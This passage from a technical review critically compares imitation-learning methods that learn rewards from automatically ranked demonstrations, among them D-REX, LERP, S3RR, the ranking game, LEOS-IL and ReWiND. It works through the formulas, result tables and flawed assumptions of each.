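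Huo and colleagues derive w from a model of a demonstrator who misjudges the reward. At each choice, random error distorts the demonstrator's estimate of every action's value, and larger errors lead to worse choices. They prove that the upper limit on the performance gap between two such demonstrators grows with the square root of the difference in error size, then apply this result to noise levels. As in the D-REX proof, an upper limit does not establish how large the actual gap is. The formula is also undefined at ε = 0, which is in their noise schedule for robots, because it requires the logarithm of zero. They do not explain how they handled this case.

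LERP's average return was still higher than D-REX's on 11 of 12 tasks, including Hopper (2,809 against 1,541), HalfCheetah (1,107 against 908) and the game Kung Fu Master (19,520 against 9,570). D-REX scored higher on Q*bert, where a known loophole can inflate the score. On Ant, LERP scored 613 and D-REX 395, but the cloned policy scored 697, so neither learned reward led to an improvement. Some of the other gaps are small compared with the spread between trials.

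It is less clear that favoring close pairs caused the improvement. Huo and colleagues also trained a variant that replaces the factor 1/w with the difference between the noise levels, which gives distant pairs more influence. They measured reward correlations on runs from a better agent than any in the training data:

| Task | D-REX | LERP | Variant favoring distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
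| Hopper | −0.909 | −0.624 | −0.830 |
| Ant | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| Walker2d | −0.069 | −0.122 | 0.421 |
| Humanoid | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.608 |

LERP beats the variant on four of the five tasks, but the variant also beats D-REX on three. On the demonstrations and the noisy training runs, LERP and the variant had similar correlations on most tasks. On Hopper, all three rewards ranked the better agent's runs roughly backward, yet the LERP policy scored higher than any other method's.

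LERP can only redistribute influence among labels. If falling off a bridge ranks above standing still, a different weight doesn't reverse that.

### Weakening the learner

S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), Chen and colleagues' follow-up to SSRR, replaces noise with several AIRL policies trained under increasingly unfavorable conditions. They made this change because noise can miss the moments that matter and rarely produces behavior much worse than random. Each policy gets a degradation level between 0 and 1, which takes the place of the noise level, and the rest of the procedure follows SSRR.

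The researchers tried three ways of weakening the learner. They gave AIRL fewer demonstrations, gave its networks fewer layers, or penalized the policy for large weights. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, which leaves a sparser and presumably less capable network. The returns are true returns:

| Method | Settings, from level 0 to level 1 | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
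|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 layers | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 21 noise levels | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | – | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |

The score of 8,022 on HalfCheetah is more than six times that of the best demonstration. It is 181% higher than SSRR's score, not 415% as the paper claims. The 415 is the difference between the two scores when each is expressed as a percentage of the best demonstration's score (644% and 229%). The SSRR scores match those in the original SSRR paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison is not controlled.

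On Ant, all three variants scored below the demonstrations' average return of 1,298. Ant's usual reward includes one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. The three variants' scores are suspiciously similar, so their policies may have learned to do little more than stand still.

Increasing the weight penalty also didn't make the policy steadily worse, since the policy with λ = 10 behaved randomly but the one with λ = 100 performed well. S3RR gives λ = 100 a degradation level of 1, so it treats a good policy as the worst. Fitting a curve doesn't correct this. Suppose the rough returns of the five policies, in order of increasing λ, are 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 0 and 1,000. The closest curve that never rises stays at 1,000 for the first three policies and drops to 500 for the last two. The reward network would learn that random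 behavior and good behavior are worth the same.

The other two settings, the number of demonstrations and the number of network layers, are also doubtful ways to control performance. AIRL should improve with more demonstrations, but when Cui and colleagues varied the number from one to four on Hopper, it scored highest with one. When they varied the number of layers, each layer had only four nodes on HalfCheetah and eight on Ant. Adding more of these narrow layers may make a network harder to train without making it more capable.

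Chen and colleagues conclude that no single method of degradation is likely to suit every task, but S3RR does not help the user choose one. The best variant on HalfCheetah had the lowest correlation on Ant, and discovering this required the true reward. The method also takes more computation, because every level requires its own AIRL training.

### Ranking the learner below an expert

A learner behaves badly at the start of training, so its runs may supply the worse behavior without anyone deliberately degrading a policy. In the ranking game, Sikchi and colleagues rank the learner's runs below an expert's. The algorithm runs the current policy, trains a reward network to output 0 in the learner's states and a higher value, k, in the expert's, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats.

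If a share e of the expert's time and a share l of the learner's is spent in some state, the best output for that state is

R = k · e / (e + l).

With k = 10, a state that the expert visits three times as often as the learner gets a reward of 7.5. Once the two visit every state equally often, the reward is 5 everywhere and no longer guides the policy. The ranking therefore moves the learner toward the expert but not past it. A theorem in the paper bounds the gap between their returns in both directions, so if the learned reward and the policy are accurate enough, the learner can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. That suits the method's purpose of imitating a skilled expert, but a learner trained to imitate a clumsy demonstrator would not do much better than the demonstrator.

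The algorithm automatically generates blends that rank between the learner and the expert. It pads the two runs to equal length and takes a weighted average of their states at each step, using five different weights. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the measurements in the state, the blends are ranked correctly. Suppose a robot earns 2 points per step for each meter per second of speed. A learner moving at 1 meter per second earns 2 points per step, and an expert moving at 5 earns 10. An equal blend of the two moves at 3 meters per second and earns 6.

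With other rewards, the order can be wrong. If the learner passes a table on the left and the expert passes it on the right, the blended path goes through the table. No robot could follow that path, and if the reward penalizes collisions, it should rank below both original paths.

With a single expert run and no record of the expert's actions, the ranking game reached between 87% and 101% of the expert's score on five simulated robots. On the hardest, Humanoid, it reached 94% to 97%, compared with 78% for the best earlier method. These results used both the new loss and the blends. When Sikchi and colleagues removed the blends from one version, it learned less steadily and needed more practice.

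The blends did not help on two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand, where the learner still did poorly after long training. It solved both when given ten other runs ranked by the true reward. Sikchi and colleagues explain that automatic rankings can make a reward easier to optimize, whereas the extra runs give the learner information about behavior it has not yet tried. For example, blends of a failed attempt and a perfect one never show a pen almost slipping and being caught. The study does not compare the ranking game with D-REX.

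### Improving a poor policy step by step

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, produce a ranked sequence of policies by starting from a poor policy and improving it, whereas noise and weight penalties degrade the best available policy. They claim that, unlike D-REX, their procedure guarantees the order of the policies. They use the sequence to test existing rewards, though in principle one could also train a reward on it.

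The data are pairs of runs from the same starting state, one from an expert and one from a worse policy. The procedure clones the worse policy, then estimates the expert's values from the expert's runs. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert take over afterwards. Each update then changes the policy to

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / α),

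where A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus its average over the policy's own choices in that state, and α controls the size of the step. Suppose one of two actions has a value of 1 and the other 0, and the policy picks the better one 20% of the time. With α = 1, successive updates raise this to 40%, 65% and 83%.

Wang and colleagues state that every exact update raises the true return from every state until the policy matches the expert. This requires an optimal expert and exact values. Exact values are hard to get from demonstrations alone. The reward for an action equals its value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so anyone who knows the exact values and how the environment responds can calculate the reward. But even perfect demonstrations fit many different rewards, and therefore many different sets of values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that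 scarce data make the estimates unreliable.

The guarantee can fail even when both conditions hold. Suppose a robot can wait beside a bridge, which earns 0 and ends the run, or step onto it. On the bridge, a good step earns 1 and a bad one −1, and either ends the run. The expert always crosses safely, so stepping onto the bridge has a value of 1. A poor policy steps on 10% of the time and then makes the good step only 1% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, the updates go like this:

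| Updates | Steps onto the bridge | Makes the good step | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 7% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 45% | 36% | −0.13 |
| 3 | 69% | 80% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 86% | 97% | 0.80 |

The first update in effect halves the quality of the policy, because it sends the robot onto the bridge more often before it can cross. The expert's values don't reflect this danger because they are calculated as if the expert will take the next step. Noise rankings have the same problem when danger lies on the skilled route, although there the policy is moving away from skilled behavior rather than toward it.

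To judge a reward, Wang and colleagues pick several policies from the sequence, rank them by their returns under that reward, and compare this ranking with their order in the sequence using Spearman's rank correlation. The result, which they call the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. Even the true reward would score only 0.7 on the five bridge policies.

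They compared this with two other ways of generating the sequence. One adds increasing Gaussian noise to a policy cloned from the expert, a variation on D-REX, which replaces actions with uniformly random ones. The other saves an adversarial imitation learner at successive stages of training, following a 2025 method called APEC. They tested each on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal:

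| Reward under test | DoorKey, noise | DoorKey, training stages | DoorKey, step-by-step | HalfCheetah, noise | HalfCheetah, training stages | HalfCheetah, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward, harmlessly reshaped | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a side goal | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
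| Large bonus for a side goal | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The top row is the most useful for judging the ranking assumption because it compares each automatic order with the order of the true returns. Noise did well on HalfCheetah, as it usually does, and less well on DoorKey. With five policies, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.83 means that typically one or two neighboring pairs were swapped. A DoorKey run scores 0 unless the agent reaches the goal, so several noisy policies may have failed and received the same score. The noise sequence also scored a reward with a misleading bonus higher than the true reward. The step-by-step sequence did not have this problem, and the flaw in its guarantee caused little visible harm on these tasks.

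In the bottom row, the DoorKey scores are negative because better policies finish sooner and collect less of a constant reward. The HalfCheetah result is puzzling because all runs are equally long there, and a random reward should score near zero on average.

The comparison also favors the step-by-step method because it receives the worse runs as well as the expert's, while the other two get only the expert's. D-REX was designed for someone who has a few mediocre demonstrations and no expert, and this procedure would not help that person. Wang and colleagues did not train any policies on rewards learned from their sequences.

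### Finding differences in skill that already exist

Demonstrations recorded by people of different ability already contain worse behavior. LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning), the method in *Imitating the Imperfect*, is meant to find it without labels for who is skilled. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions.

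The method trains a network to guess which demonstrator produced each state–action pair. Suppose Ann acts optimally 90% of the time and Bob 10%, and each supplies half the data. If a pair is optimal with probability x, it came from Ann with probability

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

If the network attributes a pair to Ann with probability 0.74, x is therefore 0.8. This works only if their skills differ. If both acted optimally half the time, the probability would be 0.5 for every pair, whatever x was.

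The skill levels are unknown, so the algorithm starts with random guesses. It uses them to score all pairs, calculates the share of each demonstrator's pairs that score above 0.5, takes those shares as the new skill levels, and repeats. If the estimated levels are nearly identical, it starts again. An expert then answers a few questions to determine which end of the scale is good.

The algorithm then uses the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. The scoring network keeps training on the learner's new runs as examples of suboptimal behavior, while the algorithm periodically reselects the best-looking demonstration data. This addresses the criticism of D-REX's fixed reward, but it creates a risk because the learner's runs still count as suboptimal after it has become good. The algorithm therefore stops reselecting once the chosen data stabilize. Without this stop, the average return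 on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

The tests used six simulated demonstrators, whose data mixed two saved versions of the same agent. Their skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one:

| Task | Weaker version | Stronger version | LEOS-IL, mixed skill | Best rival, mixed skill | LEOS-IL, low skill | Best rival, low skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
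| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

The competing methods in the table do not include a version of GAIL that received only the optimal data. In the mixed-skill test, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as the best competing method on every task. In the low-skill test, where about 90% of the data came from the weaker agent, it again scored at least twice as high on every task except HalfCheetah, where it scored about 1.8 times as high. But it never reached the stronger agent's level. LEOS-IL recovers good behavior already in the data, whereas D-REX tries to outperform the best demonstration.

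The simulated demonstrators also fit the method's assumption exactly, because they all make the same mistakes and differ only in how often. Real drivers who each handle a different corner badly would not fit it. The researchers also gave the algorithm a rough figure for the share of the data that was optimal, which a user would have to guess. Overestimating this share hurt performance much more than underestimating it, which did little damage. In the harder test on Ant, where the true share was 10%, the return was 5,888 with a setting of 5% but only 1,757 with a setting of 20%.

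*Imitating the Imperfect* argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and that its method, LEOS-IL, has an advantage over D-REX because it does not rely on a steady decline. The paper reports no experiment on this point and did not test D-REX. A fair comparison would also be hard, since D-REX can start from one demonstrator, while LEOS-IL needs at least two of unequal skill.

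### Making failures out of successful videos

A reward network trained only on videos of robots succeeding may give high rewards to failures, because its training data contains none. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by playing parts of successful videos backward. If a video of a robot picking up a cup runs in reverse from the moment of the grasp, the robot appears to drop the cup.

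The network receives a video and an instruction and predicts how much of the task is done. In an ordinary recording of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. To simulate a failure, the algorithm plays the video forward to a random frame and then plays a random number of frames backward. If a 100-frame recording plays to frame 60 and then rewinds 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. Training also includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is always 0.

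Rewinding needs no noisy policy and no robot time, and the label changes at the exact frame where things start to go wrong, whereas a D-REX label covers a whole run or snippet. But rewinding assumes that failure looks like success in reverse. A robot that drops a cup may roughly retrace its path, but one that knocks the cup over and spills the water does something that isn't in the original video. Some rewound videos are also physically impossible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that this should do no harm, since the robot will never produce such sequences and the network will never have to score them.

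The targets also assume good demonstrations. Progress rises with every frame of the original, so if a person scrapes a table leg on the way to the charging dock, the scrape counts as progress. ReWiND therefore suits someone who has a small set of competent recordings, about five for each of 15 to 20 tasks, and wants the robot to learn new tasks from instructions alone. The full system did about twice as well as rival methods in simulation and improved a real two-armed robot's existing policies fivefold. Those gains came partly from a large collection of other robot videos and a human who confirmed each success during the final training, so the effect of rewinding alone is unclear.

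A progress estimate can also rank behavior directly. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a method that compares short segments of robot behavior by how much progress each one makes, then uses the resulting preferences to fine-tune the robot's policy. The method scores a segment by adding up the changes in estimated progress from step to step. A robot that advances steadily from 10% to 60% over ten steps scores 0.5, while one that sits idle at 80% for ten steps scores 0. Adding up the raw progress values would rank the idle robot higher, with a total of 8 against about 3.5.

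It also discards pairs whose totals are too close to rank reliably. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs with similar noise levels for the same reason, but a progress score, unlike a noise level, depends on what happened in each run. The score could therefore correctly rank a robot that reached its dock despite heavy noise above one that got stuck with less. The accuracy of the labels then depends on the progress estimate, which has to detect when a robot is stuck.
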